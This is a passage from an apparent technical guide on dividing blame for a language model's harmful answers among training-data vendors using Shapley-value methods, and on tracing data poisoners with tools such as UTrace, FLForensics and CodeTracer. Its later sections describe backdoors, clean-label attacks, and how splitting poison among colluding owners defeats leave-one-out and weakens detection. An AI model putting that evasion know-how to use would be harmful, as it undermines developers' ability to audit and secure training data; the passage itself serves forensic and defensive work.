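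To divide blame, an investigator can let q be a question about doses paired with a harmful answer. A fall in the loss on q means the harmful answer has become more likely, so the harm share is the payoff's share with its sign reversed. If the calculation is exact, the shares add up to the total rise in the log-probability of the harmful answer during the run. They are therefore measured relative to the model at the start of the run, and on a logarithmic scale rather than as a percentage of harmful answers.

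Calculating the payoff of every set in a batch would still take too long. But a single step changes the parameters very little, so a straight-line (first-order) approximation to the loss is usually accurate. The share of example z at step t is then approximately

φₜ(z) ≈ −ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

This is large when training on z pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the harmful answer itself would.

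The first-order formula makes the payoff of a set the sum of one term for each example. An example's marginal contribution is then the same whichever set it joins, so there is nothing to average and its Shapley value is just its own term. The formula consequently misses any redundancy or combination among examples in the same step. The second-order version adds a correction for how each example interacts with the rest of the batch:

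(ηₜ² / 2) ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ H Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θₜ)

where H describes the curvature of the loss on q and the sum covers the whole batch.

A model with a single parameter shows the difference. Suppose the parameter θ starts at 0, the loss on the harmful answer is ½(1 − θ)², and two vendors supply identical examples that each raise θ by 0.5. Together they reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0. The steps are unrealistically large so that the errors are easy to see.

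| Fall in loss credited to each vendor | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step, exact | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Same step, first-order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Same step, second-order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Vendor 1's step first, exact | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a different problem, which no correction within a step can remove. When the examples fall in successive steps, vendor 1 gets three times vendor 2's share for the same data, because the model has already learned most of what the second example teaches by the time it arrives. Ordinary Data Shapley would average over both orders, but In-Run Data Shapley uses the order that occurred, which the developer or a random number generator determined.

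The method also holds the later steps fixed, so it measures what an example did at its own step but not how the rest of training would have gone without it. Suppose sound medical answers do no harm themselves but prepare the model to learn a bad habit from a later source. The sound answers would get a share close to zero and the later source would get nearly all the blame, even if the model would not have learned the habit without the sound answers.

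There is still a good argument for looking at one run, because the released model harmed the patient, and ordinary Data Shapley gives weight to models that nobody released. In-Run shares describe the released model's training history, so they suit an account of how that particular model came to misbehave. Judging how dangerous a vendor's data is in general requires an average over many runs.

For one layer of a neural network, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the error signals passed back to it. The researchers multiply these short lists instead of building the full gradients, so the method needs little extra computation. The first-order version takes about as long as ordinary training, and the second-order version about twice as long. Both are more than 30 times as fast as calculating a separate gradient for every example.

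The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that takes about four days to train on one graphics processor. They compared the approximate payoffs with exact ones for random sets of examples from a batch, leaving out the most extreme 20% of results.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | below 5% | below 2% |
| 0.0001 | below 10% | below 4% |

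These figures measure the error in a single step's payoff, not in a source's final share. They also don't account for the optimiser. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained GPT-2 with AdamW, which rescales the update to each parameter. Most language models are trained with an optimiser of this kind.

A retraining test gives better evidence that the shares reflect how the texts affect the model. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values, so they seemed to make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. After the researchers removed the texts with negative values, a new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The first-order values worked about as well as the second-order ones, which suggests that interactions within a batch mattered little here. They may matter more if a developer trains on a small dataset with many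 near-copies in each batch.

Another experiment is relevant to contributors whose words never appear in the output. The researchers had GPT-4 write new passages on topics loosely related to particular training texts. They then ranked about 320,000 texts by second-order value, and the original came around 142nd on average. A search for shared words ranked it around 20,900th. A harmful answer could likewise depend heavily on a text it does not resemble, and a search for matching phrases would miss that text.

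### One model per source for preference data

Preference tuning allows a shortcut that avoids training a model on every combination of sources. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) train one model on each source and use these models to infer how a model tuned on any set of sources would score a given answer. Nine sources then need nine training runs instead of 511, one for each combination.

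The method applies to a family of techniques that train directly on preference pairs, including the widely used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called IPO. These techniques start from a reference model and reward the new model for raising the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Tamine's team imagine tuning the model on one source after another, with each result serving as the reference for the next source. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of an answer, whatever came before it. The score of answer y to prompt x after tuning on the set S is therefore

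s(x, y) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ]

where π₀ is the model before tuning, πᵢ is the model tuned on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in S. The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every answer to the same prompt, so it is enough for deciding which answer the model would favour.

Suppose a model favours a safe answer over a harmful one by 2 units of log-probability before tuning. Tuning on source 1 alone cuts this lead to 0.5, and tuning on source 2 alone cuts it to 1. Under the formula, tuning on both would change the lead to 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model would favour the harmful answer. Neither source causes the harm alone, so the Shapley value divides the blame equally between them. The method can therefore detect some harms that arise only when sources are combined, even though it just adds the changes in log-probability. It cannot detect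 cases in which one source changes what the model learns from another, as clean data did in the backdoor experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested how much this matters. They divided UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources by where the prompts came from, and tuned four small language models on sets of three, six and nine sources. For 512 new pairs, they compared the inferred lead of one answer over the other with the lead in a model tuned on the whole set. They also changed the order of the sources. In every case, the average discrepancy was less than twice the difference from repeating the same training with a new random seed.

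Developers usually mix their preference data instead of tuning on one source at a time. On the smallest model, the two procedures differed by 1.20 to 1.43 times the variation between repeated runs, and the gap grew with the number of sources. They ranked the answers differently in only 1.3% to 3.0% of pairs. This is encouraging for a handful of sources, but the researchers did not test larger models or a harmful behaviour.

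To calculate shares, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt with the untuned model and worked out which answer each of the 512 sets of sources would favour. Three reward models, which are AI systems that grade answers, then scored the chosen answers. The shares were broadly consistent across the reward models. Sources with a large positive share under one tended to have a positive share under the others, and several sources stayed near zero under all three. For the Qwen2.5 model, two sources of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, had shares clearly different from the rest under one reward model.

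An investigator of harm should add harmful answers from the released model to the procedure's list of answers. The untuned model may never produce such answers, as with the Olmo 2 behaviour that Goodfire studied, and no set of sources can favour an answer that isn't on the list. The method also requires each preference pair to belong to a single source, so it could not divide blame among the 20 models that wrote the answers in Olmo 2's preference data. Most of those pairs combine answers from two different models.

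### Shares when there are many sources

As more sources join, each share shrinks and becomes harder to estimate. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out how fast this happens. They keep one source fixed, add others drawn independently from the same population, and show that the fixed source's Shapley value approaches

φᵢ ≈ (sᵢ / s̄) × cᵢ × Hₙ₋₁ / n

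where sᵢ is the size of the source, s̄ is the average size of the others, and Hₙ₋₁ is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n−1). The term cᵢ measures how far the source's data differs from the population average in ways that affect the score.

The sum appears because data gets diluted. Adding source i to k typical sources changes the overall mixture by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k, and the Shapley value averages these changes, giving every k the same weight. The last factor is about 0.18 with 20 sources and 0.0075 with 1,000, so a share becomes about 24 times smaller when the number of sources becomes 50 times larger.

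An error that was acceptable with 20 sources may exceed a source's whole share when there are many more. In the worst case, the number of sampled orders must grow faster than n²/(ln n)², where n is the number of sources, for the error to become small relative to the share. Going from 20 sources to 1,000 multiplies that quantity by about 470, and each order also takes 50 times as many trainings. In a simulation with up to 3,500 sources, permutation sampling improved faster than this worst case suggests, because a source's contribution varied less as the sets grew. The simulation used an artificial score and involved no trained models.

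Tamine and colleagues suggest using their formula as a benchmark for estimates when the exact shares are infeasible to compute. The formula can mislead when the shares represent blame. If 1,000 vendors all supply equally bad advice, none differs from the average, so cᵢ is zero and the formula assigns each vendor no share of the harm, although the true Shapley value is a thousandth. This gap is within the theorem's error term, which is of order 1/n, but someone who used the formula alone would conclude that nobody was responsible. The theorem also assumes that the score changes smoothly with the mixture of data and that sources are independent. A backdoor that appears suddenly violates the first assumption, and vendors who copy from one another violate the second.

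### Matching the method to the case

Methods based on retraining need the data labelled by source, the starting model and the training settings, but nothing recorded during the original training run. To use In-Run Data Shapley, the developer must either choose the test questions before training and calculate the shares at each step, or save copies of the model during training, with a log of the learning rates and the examples in each batch, and estimate the shares later. A developer who expects disputes should keep the copies and the log, because without them the only way to calculate In-Run shares for a released model is to repeat the run exactly.

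The limits in the table are rough and depend mainly on the cost of one training run.

| Number of sources | Model | Access | Feasible method | Records from during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Any that the investigator can afford to train 31 times | Data and starting model | Train on every set | None |
| 6 to 30 | Small model or short fine-tuning run | Data and starting model | Permutation sampling, with truncation if the score levels off | None |
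| 6 to 30 | Large model | Data and starting model | Group the sources, or use a smaller model and check a few sets on the large one | None |
| Up to a few dozen | Model tuned on preference pairs | Each source's pairs and the model before tuning | One model per source | None |
| Hundreds of similar, independent sources | Small model whose score changes smoothly with the data | Data and starting model | Permutation sampling, with the asymptotic formula as a check | None |
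| Thousands of sources, or single examples | Large model, including in pretraining | The developer's training system | In-Run Data Shapley | Shares calculated at each step, or saved models with batch and learning-rate logs |
| Any | Any | Finished model only | None | Not applicable |

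## Testing whether the shares are stable enough to rely on

Two investigators who use the same method can report different shares for the same vendor. The difference may come from the random seeds used in training, the orders sampled, the test questions, the way the answers were scored or the data included from other contributors. An investigator should test these five causes separately, because more computation reduces the differences due to some of them but not others.

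### Random seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will usually have different harm scores, and so different shares for the contributors.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured this effect on small image models. They took 20 images from a standard collection, five of them mislabelled, and calculated each image's value in five runs that differed only in the random seed. They measured the correlation between rankings from different runs, where 0 means no relation.

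| Method | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were close to random. In a related test, fewer than 10% of the images that either method ranked in the top half stayed there in every run.

Leave-one-out compares only two models, so an unlucky seed for either one directly changes the result. The Shapley value uses many more models but gives each size of set the same total weight. With 20 sources, the single set of all 19 others counts as much as all 92,378 sets of nine others together, so noise in one model can still move a share. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight:

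βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources. No single model has much effect on the result when there are many sources.

Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue. Semivalues are the rules that satisfy all the Shapley axioms except, in most cases, efficiency, and they include leave-one-out. The proof concerns two sources, one of which does more harm than the other by at least τ points on average, whatever the size of the set they join. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the scores that could reverse their order. Applying the formulas to small and large groups gives these margins, in multiples of τ:

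| Number of sources | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The Banzhaf value is a great improvement on the Shapley value when there are hundreds of images, but barely improves on it when there are only four vendors. With two or three sources, both values always rank the sources in the same order.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. When Wang and Jia used Banzhaf and Shapley values to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did better on eight of 13 datasets, equally well on one and worse on four.

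To test for seed noise, an investigator can train on each set with at least five seeds and calculate the shares separately for each seed. The average describes the data's usual effect, but the patient used one model, trained with one seed. If the harm score rises by 30 points on average and by 36 in the released model, the average shares account for only 30 of the 36 points, and the investigator should report the other 6 separately.

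### What Banzhaf values leave unpaid

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so the values need not add up to the total harm. Suppose three vendors with identical effects together cause 30 points of harm.

| When the 30 points arise | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when all three are present | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| When any two are present | 10 | 15 | 45 |

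If vendors were billed according to these figures, victims would lose a quarter of their compensation in the first case, and vendors would pay one and a half times the loss in the second.

Rescaling the values to add up to 30 corrects the total but breaks linearity, the property that kept the polluters' bills the same in the fish farm example. Suppose 30 points of medical harm require vendors 1, 2 and 3 together, and vendor 1 alone causes another 30 points of legal harm. Vendor 1 is assigned 40 points if the investigator rescales the medical and legal values separately, but about 42.9 if the investigator adds the values before rescaling.

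The Banzhaf value also has a practical advantage for finding bad data, where a ranking is enough, because every trained model helps to estimate every source's value. An investigator can train models on random sets that include each source with a probability of one half, then subtract the average score of the models trained without a source from the average score of those trained with it. Wang and Jia showed that no other semivalue allows this simple comparison. When a loss must be fully divided, it makes more sense to calculate Shapley shares and use the Banzhaf ranking as a check.

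### Sampling error

Permutation sampling adds noise because the investigator draws only some of the possible orders. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) distinguishes this from the noise that arises when contributors supply only samples of their data. In its example, hospitals with large patient databases each send 500 randomly chosen records at a time. A new batch can change a hospital's Shapley value even if the calculation for each batch is exact.

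Jia and Pei draw a batch from every contributor, estimate the shares over many orders, and repeat this with new batches. They tested the method on wine quality data divided among ten contributors. Going from 10 to 200 batches reduced the variance of the average share by 94%, close to the 95% that theory predicts. Using 1,000 orders per batch instead of 100 reduced it by only about 20% to 40%. Most of the noise therefore came from the choice of records, and extra orders cannot reduce that part.

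This choice matters less in a dispute about past harm if the vendor delivered one fixed file and the developer trained on all of it. The investigator should then use that file in every run. Redrawing the data is useful when the developer is deciding whether to buy from the vendor again, or when the investigator has used only part of the file to save computation.

Reusing a stored pool of records can hide some of the uncertainty, because repeated draws from one pool don't show how much the results would differ with another. With 200 batches and 1,000 orders per batch, the variance of the average wine shares was almost six times as high between stored pools as between sets of fresh batches.

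For a fixed file, an investigator can divide the sampled orders into ten groups, calculate the shares in each group and compare them. Reusing one stored score for each set keeps variation between seeds out of the comparison. If the shares vary much less between groups than between runs with different seeds, the investigator should use the remaining computation to run more seeds.

Some methods estimate their own error. *DUPRE* (2025) predicts the scores of sets that nobody has trained on and gives an uncertainty band for each share. In a test with five owners of image data, the bands narrowed as the researchers evaluated more sets, and one version's bands always contained the true shares. These bands reflect the error from skipping sets, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions or harm score.

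### The test questions

Noise in the validation set can bias the shares as well as make them less precise. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item according to the most similar training examples. They added random noise to the validation items and left the training data unchanged. The Shapley values of the training examples shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive.

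The noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation item. For items near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions increasingly cancel out. For other items, the noise mainly reduces the number of training examples with a positive value.

If the same thing happens in language models, badly worded dose questions could make a harmful vendor look nearly harmless. Shen and colleagues tested only nearest-neighbour classifiers on fairly small datasets, so their result is a reason to check the questions but not to adjust the shares. They also propose a way to restore the original spread of values, but it needs results from the clean validation set, and an investigator who has clean questions would do better to use those directly.

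Random variation from the choice of questions is easier to measure. If a model answers 35% of all possible dose questions harmfully, the standard error of its measured rate is about 3.4 points with 200 random questions and 1.1 points with 2,000. The harm score is an average over questions, and the shares are linear in that score, so each share is also an average over questions. An investigator can save every model's answers, resample the questions many times with replacement, and recalculate the shares each time without training any more models.

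A second person should write new questions from the same written definition of harm, and the investigator should put them to the saved models, because resampling the original questions does not correct any flaws in them. If a vendor's share depends heavily on who wrote the questions, the definition is probably too vague to justify billing the vendor.

### The harm score

Unlike the other causes of instability, the choice of score is not random. Tamine and colleagues found that training examples could rank very differently under accuracy and the F1 score. They also found that the Banzhaf value gave more consistent rankings than the Shapley value on seven of eight datasets. The table shows the correlation between the rankings under the two scores for three of those datasets.

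| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Pol shows that changing the sharing rule does not remove the need to test the score. Diehl and Wilson likewise found that the Banzhaf value was much more stable than the Shapley value when they changed the treatment of very small sets, but that both were about equally unstable when they changed the scale of the score. Leave-one-out keeps the same ranking when the scale is stretched, though its values change.

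A decision can be more stable than the values it is based on. Diehl and Wilson considered a rule that removes the lowest-valued 10% of data points. Depending on the dataset and which choice they varied, between 2% and 5% of all points could switch between being kept and being removed. The outcome stayed the same for most points, even though many changed greatly in value.

Tamine and colleagues offer a simple way to test a score that combines two measures. They plot each contributor as a point on a graph, using its shares under the two measures as coordinates. Each choice of weights corresponds to a direction on the graph, and the contributors' order along that direction is their ranking under those weights.

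Suppose vendor 1 has shares of 12 points for medical harm and 3 for legal harm, while vendor 2 has 8 and 9. If w is the weight on medical harm and 1 − w the weight on legal harm, their combined shares are equal when

12w + 3(1 − w) = 8w + 9(1 − w)

This gives w = 0.6, so Vendor 1 has the larger share only if medical harm gets more than 60% of the weight. The parties can then argue about whether medical harm should get that much weight without training another model.

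The investigator should report the range of shares across all the scores that the parties consider defensible. Averaging the shares would hide how much they differ, and the average would depend on which scores the investigator included.

### The other data in the pool

A contributor's share also depends on what other people supplied. In the earlier example, source A has a share of 20 points when the developer also trains on B and 10 when it doesn't. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, propose removing this dependence by averaging. The distributional Shapley value of an example z is

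ν(z) = E[ φ(z; B ∪ {z}) ]

where φ is the ordinary Shapley value, B is the rest of the dataset, and E is the average over datasets drawn from the same population.

Proofs show that similar examples have similar values, and that a small change in the population changes the values only slightly. Both proofs assume that replacing one example with a similar one changes the score very little. A backdoor that depends on an exact cue may violate this assumption.

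The distributional value is better suited to judging what a contributor could have expected than what its data did. Source C, which supplied sound medical answers, had a share of 14 points because its answers completed the harm from source A. If only one pool in a thousand contained anything like A, and C did no harm in the others, C's average share would be 0.014 points. This average helps to show that the harm was hard to foresee, but it is not C's share of the harm that occurred, because the developer did train on A.

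The average also depends on which population the investigator chooses. A vendor accused of supplying dangerous data will prefer a population in which most developers filter that data out.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference*, add a confidence interval. It indicates how much an example's value might change if data from the same population replaced the rest of the dataset. They proved that, under certain conditions, a suitable estimate of the value approaches a normal distribution as the dataset grows. An investigator can then test whether the value equals a proposed figure c with the statistic

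W = (estimated value − c) / standard error

If the absolute value of W is above 1.96, the test rejects the proposed figure at the 5% level. Wu and colleagues suggest that a buyer could use the interval to judge whether a seller's price is reasonable.

Rejecting c = 0 would be evidence that the data affects the harm score on average across similar datasets, but it would not show that the effect is large or that anybody was at fault. The theory also assumes many examples drawn independently from one population, so its formula is not justified for five very different vendors.

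When there are only a few vendors, a simpler test is to leave out one vendor and recalculate the others' shares. An investigator who has already trained on every combination of sources can do this from the stored scores. If a vendor's share changes a lot, it depends on the omitted vendor's data.

### Data Shapley against random selection

Even perfectly stable shares may not tell a developer which of two datasets would produce the better model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that Shapley values alone may be no better than guessing for this choice, because very different situations can have the same shares. With 20 sources, the calculation condenses more than a million scores into 20 numbers.

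Their three-contributor example can be restated in terms of harm. In the first case, each vendor causes a separate 10 points of harm. In the second, vendors 1 and 2 supply the same bad examples, which cause 20 points, and vendor 3 causes a separate 10. Each vendor's share is 10 points in both cases. Removing vendor 1 lowers the harm by 10 points in the first case but doesn't change it in the second, because vendor 2 still supplies the same examples.

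The theorem is a worst-case result that makes no assumptions about the score. Wang and colleagues also proved that Data Shapley selects the best dataset of a given size when the data divides cleanly into good and bad examples, so that replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. The selected dataset must be the same size as the good part. A file of wrong doses mixed with correct ones may come close to meeting these conditions, but data whose harm depends on combinations of examples often will not.

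In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain why selecting data by Shapley value can fail. Overall accuracy combines many abilities, and two examples with equal values may teach the same ability or different ones. Choosing the highest-valued examples can therefore produce a dataset full of near-duplicates. They instead calculate each training example's value separately for each validation item, and favour examples that help with items the selected data does not yet cover. This substantially improved selection in their tests.

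Neither paper refutes the use of Shapley shares to divide a past loss, since dividing a total does not predict how a model trained on different data would behave. But both rule out using a list of shares to decide how to fix the model. A developer who wants to remove two vendors' data should retrain the model with both left out and check the result. Reporting shares separately for each type of question would also show which vendors cause the same harm and which cause different harms.

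### Single examples and whole sources

Most of the alarming evidence about noise concerns individual examples. *Beta Shapley* (2021) compared the average contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples to sets of different sizes. Once the sets had more than 150 examples, the 95% bands for the two groups overlapped on every dataset. The paper proposes giving more weight to small sets, where the difference is clearer. This helps find bad labels, but it is less suitable for assigning blame because small sets are the least informative about the released model.

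Shares for whole sources should be less noisy than shares for single examples, because the effects of many examples add up while the noise from training stays about the same. Suppose a vendor supplies 1,000 bad examples that each raise the harm score by 0.01 points, for a total of 10 points, and that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Comparing one model trained with the vendor's file to one trained without it then measures the 10-point effect with a standard error of about 4.2 points, less than half the effect. Measuring one example's effect with the same relative precision would take about a million such comparisons.

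The published results fit this reasoning but do not test it directly. The shares assigned to nine preference datasets were broadly consistent across reward models, while the most influential individual examples often differed between language models.

Grouping reduces noise but does not remove the effect of the developer's choices. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) studied systems in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and a central server combines their updates. The organisations' shares differed greatly depending on how the server combined the updates. The shares are not guaranteed to agree even when the resulting models perform equally well.

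*FedRandom* (2026) treats the shares from different combining methods as noisy measurements of one true contribution and averages them. This is reasonable for a payment scheme whose members have agreed to it. An investigation into blame, however, concerns a released model that the developer trained with one particular method. Averaging would mix that model's shares with shares for models nobody released. The developer's choice of method may also be part of the investigation.

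### What a share of 12 points supports

Suppose an investigator calculates a vendor's share five times with different seeds. The average is 12 points out of 30, and the standard deviation is 8. The standard error of the average is 8/√5, or about 3.6. For five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side:

12 ± 2.78 × 3.6 ≈ 2 to 22 points

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their results roughly follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with only five runs. If only the seeds changed between runs, the interval leaves out uncertainty about the questions, the score and the other data.

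For debugging, this result is more than enough to justify a closer look at the vendor's data. The next step is a retraining check, and if the suspicion is wrong, the check will mainly have wasted a few training runs.

**Withholding payment.** The interval excludes zero, so there is fair evidence that the data raises the harm score on average. The evidence is weaker if the investigator tested 20 vendors and picked out this one, because a 5% test would produce about one false alarm on average if all 20 were harmless. The result also doesn't settle how much payment to withhold. If the contract allowed withholding only for a share above 5 points, the result would narrowly fail a one-sided test at the 5% level, because the test's lower limit is about 4.4 points.

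If the contract permits it, a developer could reasonably hold back a small part of the payment while the investigator does more runs. About 30 runs would narrow the interval to 3 points on either side if the standard deviation stayed at 8. With five sources and every set retrained in each run, 30 runs would require training 930 models.

The investigator should compare two vendors' shares within each run to decide which is larger, because the separate intervals for the two shares may overlap even if one vendor's share is larger in every run.

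Civil courts in many countries ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and a 95% confidence interval does not answer that question. The method used to calculate the interval would capture the true average in 95% of repeated investigations, but this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the vendor caused the harm. An interval that included zero would not clear the vendor either, because the evidence could still make some contribution more likely than not.

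Even exact rates of harmful answers may not be enough alone to show that an individual patient's answer probably depended on the vendor's data. If removing the data would lower the rate from 35% to 23%, only about a third of the harmful answers would depend on it. Putting the patient's own question many times to models trained with and without the data would give better evidence.

The result could therefore support a finding that the vendor's data contributed to the overall harm, provided the other checks agree, but it is a weak basis for dividing the loss exactly. If a court must choose a figure, 12 points is the best estimate from these runs, but the court should also see the interval and the range of estimates across defensible harm scores.

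## Identifying contributors who acted in bad faith

A vendor with a share of 12 points may have made an honest mistake or planted the bad examples on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. The share would be the same either way. After a mistake, the parties have to divide the loss, but after poisoning they have to find the culprit, because honest contributors should not pay for somebody else's sabotage. The investigator therefore has to decide whether each contributor poisoned the data, and needs to know how often a finding of poisoning is wrong.

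An attacker who poisons training data also tries to mislead investigators. Some attacks attach wrong labels to examples, which a careful reader might notice. In clean-label attacks, the labels are correct and the examples have only small alterations. An attacker can also spread the poisoned examples over several accounts, or break into an honest contributor's account so that the contributor appears responsible.

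Tracing methods can show at most whose data led the model to learn the behaviour. They cannot detect intent, and a careless annotator's wrong labels may have the same effect as a saboteur's. Evidence of bad faith has to come from elsewhere, such as an odd cue that recurs in one vendor's examples with no innocent explanation, or payment records that link supposedly separate accounts.

### Tracing a mistake to a data owner

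Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, consider several data owners, such as hospitals, who train a classifier together under encryption so that nobody sees anyone else's data. The classifier later makes a suspicious mistake, and the people running it want to know whose data caused it. UTrace works in four steps:

1. At 20 to 50 points during training, the system saves the model, the learning rate and a compressed gradient for every training example. The owners can then delete their data.
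2. After the mistake, the system calculates the gradient for the misclassified input with its wrong label, and compares it with the gradient of each training example.
3. For each owner, the system averages the highest example scores, usually the top 32. An average over all the examples would hide a few poisoned ones among thousands.
4. The system flags every owner whose average exceeds a threshold. To set it, the researchers trained models on clean data, scored ordinary mistakes and chose a level that only 0.1% of honest owners would exceed.

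The score in the second step is

score(z) = Σ ηₜ cos( ∇L(z, θₜ), ∇L(ẑ, θₜ) )

where z is a training example, ẑ is the misclassified input with its wrong label, ηₜ is the learning rate and θₜ the saved model. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means that training on z pushed the model towards the mistake.

The researchers tested UTrace on photographs, pictures of clothing, film reviews and malware, usually with ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious. The table gives the percentage of malicious owners that UTrace flagged in the photograph tests.

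| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one narrow group of images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Backdoor, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| One targeted image, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |

The total amount of poison stayed the same, so each of four owners held only about a quarter of it. UTrace flagged at most 0.1% of honest owners in these tests and at most 0.4% in any of the others. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence against an owner, but an owner who isn't flagged may still be malicious. In the last row, UTrace flagged none of the four malicious owners, yet the owner with the highest score was malicious in every trial. An investigator can therefore use the ranking to decide where to look, even when no score is high enough to justify an accusation.

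### Why removing one owner at a time can fail

A more obvious test is to remove each owner's data in turn, retrain and see whether the mistake goes away. Rose and colleagues prove that this can fail completely once two owners hold the same poison. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises

α L_clean + (1 − α) L_poison

where α is the clean fraction and the two terms are the model's average losses on each kind of data. Suppose some model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds. A backdoor makes this easy, because the cue never appears in clean data. That model then also has the lowest loss on every mixture, whatever the value of α between 0 and 1. Removing one of the two poisoned datasets changes α but not the set of best models, so the mistake remains and both culprits look innocent.

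This is the same as the duplicates case, where leave-one-out gave both sources zero. The proof assumes that training always finds a best model, so in practice a removal may have some effect. An investigator who suspects collusion should remove all the suspects' data together. UTrace avoids the problem because, for a given saved model, an example's score does not depend on how many copies of it exist.

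Some earlier methods save computation by nudging the trained model away from an owner's data instead of retraining. Poison Forensics (2022) does this with groups of similar examples. If the model still makes the mistake afterwards, the method rules that group out, and it repeats this until it can rule out no more. Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with a version that nudges the model away from one owner at a time. When malicious owners mislabelled a narrow group of images, that version's detection rate fell from 92% with one such owner to 1.6% with four. But when a single owner planted a backdoor using correctly labelled data, it caught the owner 79% of the time, compared with 35% for UTrace, so it is worth running both.

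### Federated learning

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose a tracing method called FLForensics for federated learning, in which participants send a central server model updates instead of raw data. The server saves the shared model and the participants' updates at regular intervals. After a suspicious mistake, it calculates for each participant

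s = −Σ ηₜ ∇L(x, y, θₜ) · gₜ

where x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label and gₜ is the participant's update in round t. The score is high if the updates made the wrong label more likely.

This score, s, would by itself flag honest participants too. If the wrong label is "bird", a participant with many pictures of birds pushes the model towards answering "bird" to everything. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input, which can be random noise, with the same label. An honest participant with many bird pictures scores high on both, but a poisoner scores high only on s. The method clusters participants by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average s is positive. It then flags each cluster whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for the remaining clusters combined.

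The researchers ran three attacks on each of five datasets, mostly with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics flagged no honest participants in 12 of the 15 tests and at most 3.8% in the others. It missed up to 12.5% of malicious participants. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of honest participants in 13 of the tests.

However, FLForensics flags somebody whenever any cluster has a positive average score, even if nobody poisoned anything. The cutoff is the overall ratio, a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster must be at or below it. Jia and colleagues offer a separate check, in which the investigator treats the mistake as an ordinary one if s and s′ are similar in every suspect cluster. The check matters because in two tests where the planted cue had almost no effect, FLForensics missed every malicious participant and flagged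 12.5% of the honest ones.

### Code-completion models

UTrace and FLForensics need a record from training, which developers of large models often don't keep. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that doesn't need one. The paper studies attacks on models that suggest the next lines of a program, in which attackers plant insecure code in public repositories. CodeTracer starts from a single report of an insecure suggestion. A language model first writes a structured description of what makes the suggestion unsafe. A second model compares the unsafe snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data and selects the 500 most similar files. The language model then reads each file and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

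The researchers tested CodeTracer with eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. The data contained 80,000 clean files and, for all but one attack, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, whereas Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But because so few files were poisoned, 56% to 78% of the files it flagged were clean.

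Removing good files by mistake hardly matters when cleaning a dataset. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, and a developer can easily spare 72 good files out of 80,000. The mistakes would matter more if someone used the flags to accuse the people who wrote those files. These people are probably not a random sample of programmers either, because the last step checks for unsafe code, so those who wrote such code through carelessness are the most likely to be flagged.

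### False accusations and base rates

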